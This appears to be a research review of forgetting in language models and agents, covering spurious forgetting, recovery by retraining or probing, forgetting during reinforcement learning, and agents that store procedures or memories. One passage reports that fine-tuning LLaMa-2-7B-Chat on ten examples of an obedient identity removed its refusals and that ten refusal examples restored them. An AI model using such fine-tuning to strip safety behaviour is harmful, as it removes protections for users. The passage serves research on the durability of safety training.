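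In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that a language model first infers which task a prompt poses and then applies the matching skill. Fine-tuning biases this inference toward the new tasks, which suppresses older skills without removing them. A different prompt can restore a lost ability. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* that the support for this hypothesis came from synthetic data and small models.

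Sun and colleagues tested the idea on models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, which they trained on a series of ordinary language tasks. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. After later training on a topic-labeling task, a model answered "Health and Wellness" to a question it had once correctly answered "entailment". The wrong answer was a label from the newer task, as Kotha and colleagues' hypothesis predicts.

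In one experiment, the prompt included the beginning of a correct rationale, the written reasoning that leads to the answer. The largest model needed the first 40% of the rationale to reliably regain its old performance on two tasks, and the smallest needed 80%. These results are weak evidence that the models retained the skills, because Sun and colleagues found that more than 20% of a rationale can reveal information about the answer. With 20%, the larger models regained only part of their old performance.

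A second experiment used 100 questions per task that a model had answered correctly before the later training but incorrectly after it. For each question, a search procedure looked for a meaningless string that, when added to the prompt, made either the correct answer or the first fifth of a correct rationale more likely. With these strings, the models got more than 90% of the questions right.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models had kept their abilities, but the search may have supplied some of the answers. It fitted a separate string to each question, optimizing for the right answer or for reasoning that leads to it. Choosing between two labels takes only one bit of information, which a string can carry even if it means nothing to a reader. Two useful checks would be to search for strings that produce a wrong answer and to run the search on a model that never learned the task. If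 those searches succeeded as often, the 90% success rate would be weak evidence that the models had kept their abilities.

A single prompt that restored performance on a whole task would be much stronger evidence that the skill was still there, because it could not contain the answers to all the questions. If none of the prompts tried works, the skill may still be there, since researchers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

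### Retraining on some of the old examples

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a retraining test that a model could not answer from general skill. The test uses 200,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. A language model first learned statements about 100,000 of these people, then learned to answer questions about them, and finally trained on 20,000 new people.

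Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on the new people. Zheng and colleagues then trained saved copies of the model on half of the original questions for one pass and tested them on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% in a copy from the end of training. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the answers to the test questions must still have been stored in the weights.

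The scoring makes this result stronger, because before retraining only an answer's first token (a word or part of a word) had to be right, while after retraining the whole answer had to match. Zheng and colleagues also ran the test on checkpoints from the initial training, before the model had finished learning the facts about the people, which gives a baseline for what the retraining itself can teach. But half of the questions about 100,000 people is a lot of data, so the experiment shows that the facts survived, but not that they can be recovered with little data.

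Another of their experiments used far less data. LLaMa-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a safety test. Training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and then training on ten examples of refusals raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, because refusal is one general behavior, and a model without any safety training might also learn it from ten examples.

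A failed retraining test does not prove that the knowledge is gone. The examples may be too few to re-establish the form of the task, or large training steps may damage knowledge that was still there.

### Reading the internal activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network unchanged. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* compared its linear probes with probes on networks that still had their random initial weights. The table gives accuracy on the first task, which was to sort pictures into five classes.

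| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Network after the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Probe after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Probe on a random network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

Guessing gives 20% accuracy, so a probe can learn a good deal even from a random network. The other 25 to 36 points came from what the networks had learned. Some of that gain could have come from the second task, which also teaches a network to process pictures. Probing a network trained only on the second task would show how much.

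If a linear probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to separate the classes, but the network may be unable to use it. The information may still be present when the probe fails, in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Probes are also less suitable for individual facts, because a probe trained on a person's birthday learns the birthday from its training data.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) used probes to show that replaying a small buffer of old examples kept the classes separable inside the network, but that the output layer needed a much larger buffer to classify them correctly. The gap between probe accuracy and output accuracy disappeared only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. Pretrained networks lost almost none of their internal separation even with minimal replay.

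Comparing a network's activations before and after later training requires no new classifier. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores two sets of activations from 0 to 1 by how closely they agree on which inputs are similar. It ignores rotations of the activations and uniform changes in their size. A high score means the pattern of similarities is mostly unchanged, but the model may still have lost the facts. For example, if two facts have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and later training swaps them, CKA is still 1, but an unchanged output layer now gives each fact the other's answer. A low score does not prove a loss either, because the activations may have changed in ways that do not affect the answers.

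### How new facts can hide old ones

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that old facts can return while a model trains only on new ones. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half between the groups, so a person in A might come from Boston but never from a city in B's half. They then trained the model on 500 new people without showing it the old ones again.

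When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined.

The collapse came from a change that affected all the old facts together. Suppose the model's raw outputs for one person in A are 5 for Boston, 2 for Denver and 1 for Tokyo, and that Tokyo is in B's half. If training adds 6 to every answer in B's half, Tokyo has the highest output, at 7. Boston's output is still higher than Denver's, and subtracting 6 from B's half restores the right answer for this person and everyone else in A.

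Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a two-layer model. Each fact has an input vector, its key:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

The vector μ is the same for every fact, each fact has its own random vector e, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, a normalization step rescales that state to a fixed length, and the second layer produces a raw output for each answer.

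In high dimensions, the random parts of two keys are almost at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about α. A training step on one new fact therefore moves every old fact's hidden state about α times as far as the new fact's own. All the new answers lie in B's half, so the steps' shared push toward that half adds up, while the parts specific to each new fact largely cancel. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts, so the shared push acted on each state with a weight of 0.5, and a fact's own error had a weight of 1/128. The shared shift therefore happened well before the model learned the individual new facts.

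Normalization later reverses the shift. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the length of the part of a new fact's hidden state that is specific to that fact. To a first approximation, s changes at the rate

α√d · σ(σγₛ − sγᵢ) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of hidden units. The quantity γₛ measures how much the shared direction favors the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γᵢ measures the same for the specific parts. At first the model is confidently wrong about the new people, so γᵢ is negative and s grows. Once the model has learned the new people individually, γᵢ is positive and γₛ is close to zero, so s shrinks.

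Normalization fixes the total length of the hidden state, so a large shared part leaves less room for the specific part. If the shared part is three times as long as the specific part, the specific part is only about 32% of the total length. Shrinking the specific parts helps while they point to wrong answers and hurts once they point to the right ones, and training then removes the shift. Without normalization, the sγᵢ term disappears and the old facts stay inaccessible. The recovery also disappeared when the keys had too little in common or the new answers came from both halves.

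Changes specific to each old fact accumulate throughout training and cause the slow decline at the end. These changes erase the facts rather than hide them, so the recovery is only partial.

Palit and colleagues calculated how the transformer's raw outputs had changed for each old fact, then subtracted the change shared by all old facts about the same attribute. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived, because one shared correction per attribute cannot contain the separate answers for 2,000 people.

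The number of training steps before the collapse reached its low point varied by a factor of three across learning rates and batch sizes, but the low point always came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. Higher learning rates also made the collapse deeper. A single test partway through training could therefore fall at the low point and make the loss look permanent.

Palit and colleagues then tested a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B, on 422 real facts it already knew. They trained it on facts about either invented people, with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts fell in both cases. Recall recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about products, even after the model had learned all the new facts.

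This is probably because a product's name gives a clue to its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping the model predict the new answers and training never removes it. An invented name gives no such clue, so the model has to learn each fact separately. Training on new data alone can therefore restore old knowledge, but the regularities that make new facts easier to learn may also keep old ones hidden.

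To test whether learning the product facts had erased the old facts or only made them inaccessible, the researchers removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This edit restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts. But at the same accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one, so the edit did more than partly undo the training.

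These results come from one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways besides whether the names gave clues. Palit and colleagues expect this kind of recovery to be weaker on real data. They studied facts, and skills such as playing a game may not have an equivalent shared shift.

### Classifying forgetting by numerical thresholds

Retraining a copy of the model for every test is slow. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposed classifying forgetting during training from two measurements. The first is the distance between the model's average activations on the old task before and after the new training. The second is an alignment score, the cosine of the angle between the model's raw outputs and the correct answer. Forgetting counts as "true" if the distance is above 0.3. It counts as "spurious"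 if the distance is at most 0.3 and the alignment score for the first token of the answer is below 0.7.

Wang says only that the value of 0.3 came from empirical validation. The value of 0.7 has more support. Wang describes it as the lowest alignment score that gives acceptable performance. In Wang's tests, the method identified the type of forgetting correctly 88.4% of the time at a threshold of 0.7, compared with 82.1% at 0.6, 85.3% at 0.8 and 81.2% at 0.9.

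The detector also combines several measurements into a spurious-forgetting score with a threshold of 0.6. Wang places this threshold at the 75th percentile of spurious cases and says it catches most of them. By the usual meaning of a percentile, three quarters of those cases would score below the threshold, so the detector would miss them.

The detector's overall accuracy was 86% to 91% on four Qwen models and two collections of short texts, but these figures depend on how Wang decided which cases were spurious forgetting and which were true forgetting. To produce spurious forgetting, Wang froze the bottom 30% of the layers, although Zheng and colleagues had used the same kind of freezing to reduce it. To produce true forgetting, Wang trained for ten passes instead of three, with very little old data. The detector may therefore have learned to recognize heavy training rather than permanent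 loss.

Recovery times partly support Wang's labels. Recovery took 9 to 13 seconds in the cases labeled spurious and 115 to 168 seconds in those labeled true. However, the method prescribes 50 to 100 examples to repair spurious forgetting and a replay of 20% of the old data to repair true forgetting, so part of the difference may come from the different treatments.

The thresholds should be recalibrated before they are used on other models. Doubling the activations doubles the distance, even if normalization keeps the answers the same. The alignment score has a similar problem if the correct answer is represented in the usual way, with a 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. Raw outputs of (2, 0, 0) and (8, 6, 6) give identical probabilities, but if the first token is correct, their alignment scores are 1 and 0.69, and only the second score is below the threshold.

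Averaging the activations is a more serious problem. If two facts have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding 0.5 to every number moves the average by 0.71, which counts as true forgetting although the difference between the facts is intact. Swapping the two activations doesn't change the average, so the distance is zero although each fact now has the other's answer. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the shared shift made facts inaccessible and the individual changes erased them. Wang's distance detects the shift but not the individual changes, so it could classify inaccessible facts as erased and erased facts as inaccessible. The detector also uses CKA, which ignores shared shifts, so it can disagree with Wang's own definition.

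Wang acknowledges that other models and tasks may need different thresholds. To set them, a researcher would have to retrain copies of the new model and find out which losses are recoverable. The thresholds could then serve as a low-compute warning during later training.

### Where in the network forgetting occurs

Studies of individual layers have reached conflicting conclusions. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that in its image classifiers, layers near the input barely changed during the second task, while those near the output changed a lot. Resetting the last layers to their earlier values restored much of the accuracy on the first task, and resetting the first layers helped less. Retraining only the last few layers brought accuracy almost back to its original level.

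Zheng and colleagues instead link forgetting to the layers nearest the input of their language model. Freezing the bottom seven layers raised final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44%, although replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Freezing left fewer than half of the weights trainable, so part of its benefit may come from limiting change overall. When they repeatedly edited facts in another model, freezing one layer after the first round raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51%. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports damage in the attention heads of early layers and in feed-forward layers from the middle of the network onward.

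Han, Song and Park (2026) argue in *A Deafening Silence* that much of the conflict between earlier studies arises because they measured how far weights moved, which does not establish that the movement caused the forgetting. They froze one group of weights at a time while training language models on Korean text and measured how much this reduced forgetting. Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings, the weights that turn the final activations into a score for each token.

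In five settings, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest recent gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% without hindering the learning of Korean. These embeddings belong mainly to tokens that are rare in the new text. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network reduced forgetting by only 0.4% to 12.3%.

A token that never appears in the new data still receives a small downward push at almost every step. Because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, even a tiny push produces a large step if its direction is consistent. Adam also adds a constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, to the divisor. At that value, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ moves a weight 91% of a full step, compared with 0.1% when ε is 10⁻⁴. Raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings.

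Where forgetting occurred also depended on the new data. When models were trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary they already used, freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting by less than 3% in the two models with separate input and output embeddings. Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced it by 28% to 45% across three models. It is therefore unlikely that forgetting occurs in the first or last layers in every kind of training.

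Freezing weights during training can prevent forgetting even when repairing them afterward would not restore the skill. When Han and colleagues edited the same output embeddings after training, they recovered less than 5% of the loss, possibly because the rest of the network had already adapted to the changed embeddings.

### Whether fast recovery reflects general skill

A fast recovery may come from general skill rather than memory, as much of the addition network's recovery seems to have. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a ResNet trained on one set of pictures for 90 passes, on another set for 90, and on the first set again for 90. It ended with higher accuracy on the first set than a network trained on that set for all 270 passes. The second task had evidently taught it something useful for the first, so memory alone does not explain its rapid recovery.

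General skill at answering questions cannot explain the recovery in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, because a model cannot use it to work out an invented person's birthday. It also cannot explain the recovery in Palit and colleagues' experiments, where the model never saw the old facts again. Zhou used matched histories to control for familiarity with the names and answers and still found a saving specific to the learned fact.

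Zhou's model saved only about 18% of updates, while Zheng and colleagues' model recovered 96% of the lost facts after retraining on others. These figures measure different things, and Zheng and colleagues' model had also practiced the original facts for tens of thousands of steps, far longer than Zhou's.

Testing on unpracticed examples is less conclusive for skills such as refusing harmful requests or playing a game, because retraining on a few examples also teaches a model how to handle the rest. Researchers can instead retrain a matched control model that never learned the skill on the same examples. If the control reaches 90% and the original model reaches 99%, memory of the earlier training accounts for at most 9 points of the original model's score.

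## Records of which tasks language-model agents keep solving

Before researchers can test whether a lost skill is erased or only inaccessible, they have to know which skills a model has lost, and an average score doesn't identify them. Developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training. Researchers can run every checkpoint on the same problems and list those that an earlier checkpoint solved and the latest one fails.

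In this invented example, three checkpoints attempt the same ten problems:

| Checkpoint | Problems solved | Accuracy | Solved at least once so far | Once solved, now failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | 4 | None |
| Second | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 50% | 7 | 3, 4 |
| Third | 1, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 60% | 10 | 2, 3, 4, 7 |

Accuracy rises at each checkpoint, but the third checkpoint fails four problems that the model used to solve. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* splits the change in accuracy into two parts. The *attained gain* is the rise from each problem's initial score to its best score so far, and the *unrecovered loss* is the drop from that best score to its current score. Here the attained gain is 60 points and the unrecovered loss is 40, so the net improvement is 20 points.

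Losses in real training can be just as large. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of benchmark questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the last one. The paper calls this temporal forgetting rather than catastrophic forgetting because overall performance improved.

### Lucky answers and repeated successes

A problem can be listed as forgotten even if the model never learned to solve it. Suppose each of 100 checkpoints has an independent 1% chance of getting a problem right. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. If one does, the problem will look forgotten, because the last checkpoint will almost certainly fail.

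Counting a problem as solved only if at least three checkpoints solved it reduces that chance from 63% to 8%. In the table, requiring two successes removes problems 3, 4 and 7 from the list and leaves only problem 2.

The threshold has to depend on the number of checkpoints. If each of the 100 checkpoints has a 10% chance of success, at least three will almost certainly succeed, even though the model was never reliable. Neighboring checkpoints also have similar weights, so one lucky answer may recur at several checkpoints in a row. A stricter record would count a checkpoint as a success only if most of several attempts succeeded, like the mastery criterion for a game.

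### Turnover during reinforcement learning

Language models learn much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt is right, none differs from the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. Training therefore stops reinforcing solutions to problems the model always solves, while updates from other problems keep changing the same weights.

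Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tracked forgetting in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that works with images and text. They trained it on problems that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts. Accuracy on separate validation problems stopped rising after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now failed kept growing.

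They then added a review system, ReMind, to the training. When the model gets a problem right in all eight attempts, the problem has a one-in-four chance of joining a queue. At every fifth training step, a tenth of the problems come from the queue, and the model attempts them again. A problem leaves the queue if all eight attempts succeed and goes to the back if any fail. Reviews make up about 2% of the problems in training and replace new ones, so the number of attempts per step stays the same.

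Review raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.25% to 64.06%. Three further runs with review averaged 64.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, but Qin and colleagues did not repeat the run without review. With or without review, the model solved about 500 validation problems at least once, but review reduced the number of these it later failed from about 190 to 155. When two models have solved the same number of problems at some point, the one that later fails fewer of them must have higher current accuracy, so this reduction is not independent evidence of better retention.

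In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), the model failed at least one of its attempts at a problem it had previously mastered, but this may not indicate forgetting. A model that solves a problem 97% of the time will fail at least one of eight attempts about 22% of the time, without any decline in its ability. Tests with 64 attempts per problem give stronger evidence of forgetting. Of 292 problems that the original model solved in up to half of its attempts, ordinary training left 32 completely unsolved, and training with review left 20.

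Starting from one checkpoint, Qin and colleagues reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. Retention fell further below that of immediate review as the delay grew. Validation accuracy was 53.9% after one pass through the data with review and 49.7% after two passes without it, although a second pass also revisits old problems.

The choice of which problems to review mattered less. Reviewing a random selection of earlier problems, mastered or not, gave an average of 62.92% on the eight benchmarks, about 70% of ReMind's improvement, so much of the benefit may come from seeing some problems more than once. Increasing reviews to 10% of the problems lowered the average to 62.83%.

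### Forgetting within a single run

GRPO training can use the same fixed collection of problems throughout, without switching the model to a new task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* attributes some of the forgetting during this training to changes in the model itself. Training needs problems that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. As the model improves, different problems meet this condition and the solutions it generates change, so it learns from changing data even though the collection is fixed.

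To isolate the effect of this shift, the researchers saved the successful attempts from reinforcement-learning runs and trained new copies of the original models to imitate them, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused greater unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject tested. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming problems, the original order led to a loss of 12.4 points and a final accuracy of 53.2%, compared with 4.3 points and 57.0% after shuffling.

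Both copies trained on the same solutions, so the difference must come from the order of those solutions. The original order caused more forgetting, but it also produced a larger attained gain in all six cases and higher final accuracy in two, so it can still be better for learning overall.

Shuffling isn't possible during a real run because it would require solutions the model hasn't found yet, so the researchers used replay instead. They stored successful solutions and kept training the model to reproduce them alongside GRPO, favoring problems with a low recent success rate. ReMind, by contrast, stores only the problems and makes the model solve them again.

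The table shows three of the eight combinations tested. The letter puzzles are addition sums in which each letter stands for a digit. The last column shows the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Model and problems | Training | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final accuracy | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Standard | 28.2 | 17.5 | 34.4% | 68.8% |
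| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | Standard | 45.8 | 9.1 | 60.5% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | Replay | 42.4 | 6.6 | 59.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter puzzles | Standard | 31.5 | 0.2 | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter puzzles | Replay | 59.9 | 1.7 | 58.6% | 59.4% |

Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of the eight combinations, but it usually reduced the attained gain too. On mathematics, replay reduced forgetting by more than it reduced the gain. On programming, Llama lost less with replay but ended slightly less accurate than with standard training.

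Standard training also narrowed the range of problems that Qwen3-8B could solve. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 23.7% to 34.4%, but the share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts fell from 77.3% to 68.8%. Before training, it had probably solved many of the lost problems only occasionally.

Forgetting may have been most harmful on the letter puzzles, even though standard training had almost no unrecovered loss there. Both accuracy figures are 31.8%, so the trained model solved about a third of the puzzles every time and never solved the rest. If the chance of solving a puzzle falls from 2% to zero, the unrecovered loss is only 2 points, but the model cannot relearn the puzzle because GRPO can learn only from a group that includes a success. Replay avoids this by keeping the old solution in the training data.

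Replay also allowed larger training steps. On mathematics, standard training collapsed at the two highest learning rates, while training with replay kept improving. Large training steps also hurt SpireZero, the card-playing agent.

### The agent with one hundred checkpoints

In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) kept a similar record for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one article. They saved a checkpoint every five steps and tested all 100 on the same held-out questions, always choosing the most likely next token instead of sampling.

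The final checkpoint solved 2,808 questions, while 4,553 questions were solved by at least three checkpoints during training. The final checkpoint therefore failed at least 1,745 questions that three or more earlier checkpoints had solved. The gap between the number of questions solved by the current checkpoint and by all earlier ones combined widened during training. Bian and colleagues also found such a gap in four other domains: mathematics with a code interpreter, online shopping, simulated science experiments and household tasks.

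The agent did not necessarily master and then lose the skills needed for these 1,745 questions. Three successes in 100 checkpoints is weak evidence of mastery, and small weight changes can switch an answer between right and wrong even without random sampling. The scoring also required the exact expected wording, so a correct answer phrased differently could count as a failure. The number of questions solved at ten or twenty consecutive checkpoints would be a better measure of lost skills.

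Bian and colleagues tried to recover the lost questions by using the old checkpoints as teachers. The student starts as the checkpoint with the best validation score. The training then repeats four steps:

1. Find the old checkpoint that solves the most questions the student currently fails, giving extra weight to questions that have gone unsolved for longer.
2. Let the student and this teacher each attempt a batch of training questions several times, and keep only the questions on which the teacher succeeds more often.
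3. Take the student's failed attempts at those questions. At each token the student wrote, move its probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's.
4. After a fixed number of updates, test the student again and choose a new teacher.

The selection lets a student learn from a teacher that is weaker overall. In one run, the step-250 checkpoint was less accurate than the step-490 checkpoint (52.75% against 54.9%), but it solved 78 of the questions that the best student still failed, while the later checkpoint solved 57.

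The method raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks by 2.8, 7.4 and 2.6 points for three models. In an experiment on two of the benchmarks, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, it improved accuracy by 3.3 and 3.1 points. Choosing teachers at random reduced these improvements to 1.5 and 1.3 points, and teaching on every question reduced them to 0.6 and 0.5. The comparison did not include ordinary GRPO with the same extra computation, so some of the improvement may come from further training rather than from the old checkpoints.

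The recovery was incomplete. On 2,000 validation questions, a Qwen3-4B student regained 60 and lost 45 that it had previously solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, gains would exceed losses by at least 15 about 9% of the time. Bian and colleagues also chose the student's best checkpoint using the same 2,000 questions, which favors a positive result. An old checkpoint had solved all 60 regained questions, but that is weak evidence of recovered memory because there were 100 checkpoints to search.

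None of these training studies measured how many updates a model needs to relearn to solve a particular problem. Researchers could use the studies' lists to test this by retraining the model on some of the lost problems and comparing its progress with that of a matched control.

### Agents that save working programs

An agent that stores its procedures outside the model can keep them unchanged while it learns others. Li (2026) tested this in *PreAct* with agents that operate phones, desktop computers and websites by reading the screen, tapping and typing. Such an agent normally works out every step again when it repeats a task.

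When PreAct's agent completes a task, a language model turns the recording of the run into a small program of states and actions. Each state includes a check of what is on the screen, and each action moves the program to another state. The program for adding a contact, for example, checks that the contacts app is open, presses the button for a new entry, checks that the form has appeared, and fills in the fields. The name and phone number are variables, so the same program works for other contacts. If a check fails, the full agent takes over from the current screen.

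A saved program runs without calling the language model at each step. On a web benchmark, this was 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task afresh, a relearning ratio of about 0.08 to 0.12. However, most of the programs saved from that benchmark did not work, so the ratio reflects how fast a program runs rather than how long an agent typically takes when it returns to a task.

Before saving a program, PreAct resets the environment, runs the program from the beginning, and uses the benchmark's scorer to confirm that it worked. This takes 162% of the original solving time on the phone and 217% on the desktop. These figures suggest that it takes more than one repetition to make up this time, although Li writes that the first is enough. If replay is ten times faster, each repetition saves 90% of the original solving time, so it would take two repetitions on the phone and three on the desktop.

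The check is still worthwhile, because a program can run to the end without completing its task. One program filled in the contact form and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared. Li tested agents on a set of tasks and then on the same tasks again, with and without the check. The table gives the average change in the number of tasks solved.

| Platform | Tasks | Change with check | Change without check |
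|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Desktop | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Web | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

Without the check, the web agent solved an average of 5.75 tasks the first time and none the second. The model's weights had not changed, but the agent had started using faulty programs in place of its earlier methods. The phone agent may have improved partly because it could replay the tasks it had solved and retry those it had failed.

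On the web, the check rejected about 83% of the programs. With no program to run, the first version of PreAct gave up on the task. When Li changed it to use the full agent instead, it solved 7.25 tasks the first time and 6.25 the second, about the same as a competing system that replays recorded actions without checking the screen.

Saved programs can also interfere with new tasks. Li tested an agent on 30 desktop tasks with access to programs saved from six others. It solved 55.6% of the 30 tasks over three runs, compared with about 67% in a single run without the programs. The agent sometimes wasted time on a program for the wrong application because the requests shared words such as "open" and "message".

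The check also assumes that running a task twice is harmless. If the task is to send an email or make a payment, a second run would send another email or pay again, so PreAct would need another way to verify programs for such tasks.

### The cost bound for a system with stored memory

For an agent like PreAct, the cost of re-solving a task includes finding the program and any work the full agent has to do when no saved program is suitable. Let F be the cost of solving the task from scratch, s the cost of searching the store, r the cost of running a program, and p the chance that the agent finds one that works. The average cost of a return is then

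R = s + p · r + (1 − p) · F.

This leaves out time the agent spends on programs that fail. Suppose F is 1, s is 0.02 and r is 0.1. In Li's tests, the language model that selects programs found a suitable one for about 76% of reworded requests, so p is 0.76. The average effort is then 0.34, of which 0.24 comes from requests where the agent finds nothing. Making the programs run faster would barely help, but a simpler search method that found the right program every time in Li's tests would reduce the average to 0.12.

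The bound R ≤ c · F has to hold for every task, and an average R/F of 0.34 does not guarantee that. When the agent finds no program, R/F is 1.02, which exceeds the bound even at c = 1. This happened on Li's web tasks, where an agent that had to solve tasks afresh used about 50,000 tokens on the first attempt and 65,000 on the second, a ratio of 1.3.

The search can also take more effort as the agent learns more tasks, because PreAct's selector reads a description of every program in the store. If reading one description takes a thousandth of F, searching 58 programs (the size of Li's largest store) takes 0.058F, but searching 1,000 takes as much as solving the task from scratch. No constant factor would then hold for an unlimited sequence, even if every program still worked. An index that finds likely candidates without reading every description would avoid most of this growth.

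The resources an agent uses to save a program should be reported separately from those it uses to first learn the task. Adding the phone agent's 162% for saving to its first-learning total would increase the denominator from F to 2.62F and lower a relearning ratio of 0.1 to 0.04. The agent would seem to remember better only because it had used more resources on the first visit.

### Benchmarks that return to earlier tasks

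Li's agents returned to their tasks after a single pass through a short list, so their results give little information about longer sequences. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested one task repeatedly while the agent worked through about 100 others. They compared eight agents that use the same fixed language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and store memories or skills outside it.

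In each sequence, the agent first attempts the test task. It then works through five tasks that should help with the test task and attempts it again, which sets the reference score. After that, it returns to the test task every 6 to 12 tasks. It stores nothing from these attempts, so practice on the test task cannot improve its score.

Yang and colleagues chose the intervening tasks by having three language models attempt one task after seeing a worked example of another, and recording whether the example helped or hurt. They used two kinds of sequence, one in which 70% of the intervening tasks were helpful and one in which 70% were harmful.

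The benchmark's forgetting score averages only the drops below the reference result, and its backward-transfer score averages only the rises above it. Random variation inflates both scores, as it does any score based on the best past result. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer cancels this inflation and gives the net change since the reference test.

The table gives this net change, in percentage points, for five of the agents on programming tasks.

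| Agent | Mostly helpful tasks | Mostly harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | −5.3 | −14.9 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | +5.0 | −10.2 |
| Clin | −2.4 | −9.8 |
| AWM | −2.7 | −7.2 |
| SimpleMem | +1.8 | −5.8 |

BGE-M3 RAG, the simplest of the eight agents, retrieves the past attempts most similar to the current task. In the sequences with mostly harmful tasks, the five helpful tasks at the start raised its success on the test task by about 20 points, and later experience lowered it by 15 points on average. The initial rise was only 6 points in the other sequences, so the two conditions may not be fully comparable. On tasks that required several turns of tool use, the net changes for all eight agents were much smaller, between −3.4 and +1.4 points.

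These agents kept the same model throughout, so changes in its weights cannot explain the losses. A more likely cause is that they retrieved newer, misleading experiences alongside or instead of useful ones. Yang and colleagues reduced forgetting by filtering what the agent retrieves for each task, which supports this explanation. They also found that reordering the tasks in an older benchmark, LifelongAgentBench, could change which agent ranked higher.

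*LifeMem* (2026) retests agents on every earlier task after the last one and reports backward transfer for several memory methods. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 sequences of five professional assignments, and the agent must complete each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments. This score measures how well agents build on earlier work, so an agent could score well even if it could no longer repeat its first assignment.

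Success rates on old tasks do not measure how much work the agent needed to solve them again. *Continual-ARC* comes closer to measuring this, because it brings back old rules and counts the attempts and examples an agent uses. *PATH-Bench* could provide similar information if researchers also recorded the tokens and time used at each retest. They could then see whether the tokens and time needed for the same task level off or keep rising as the agent's memory fills.
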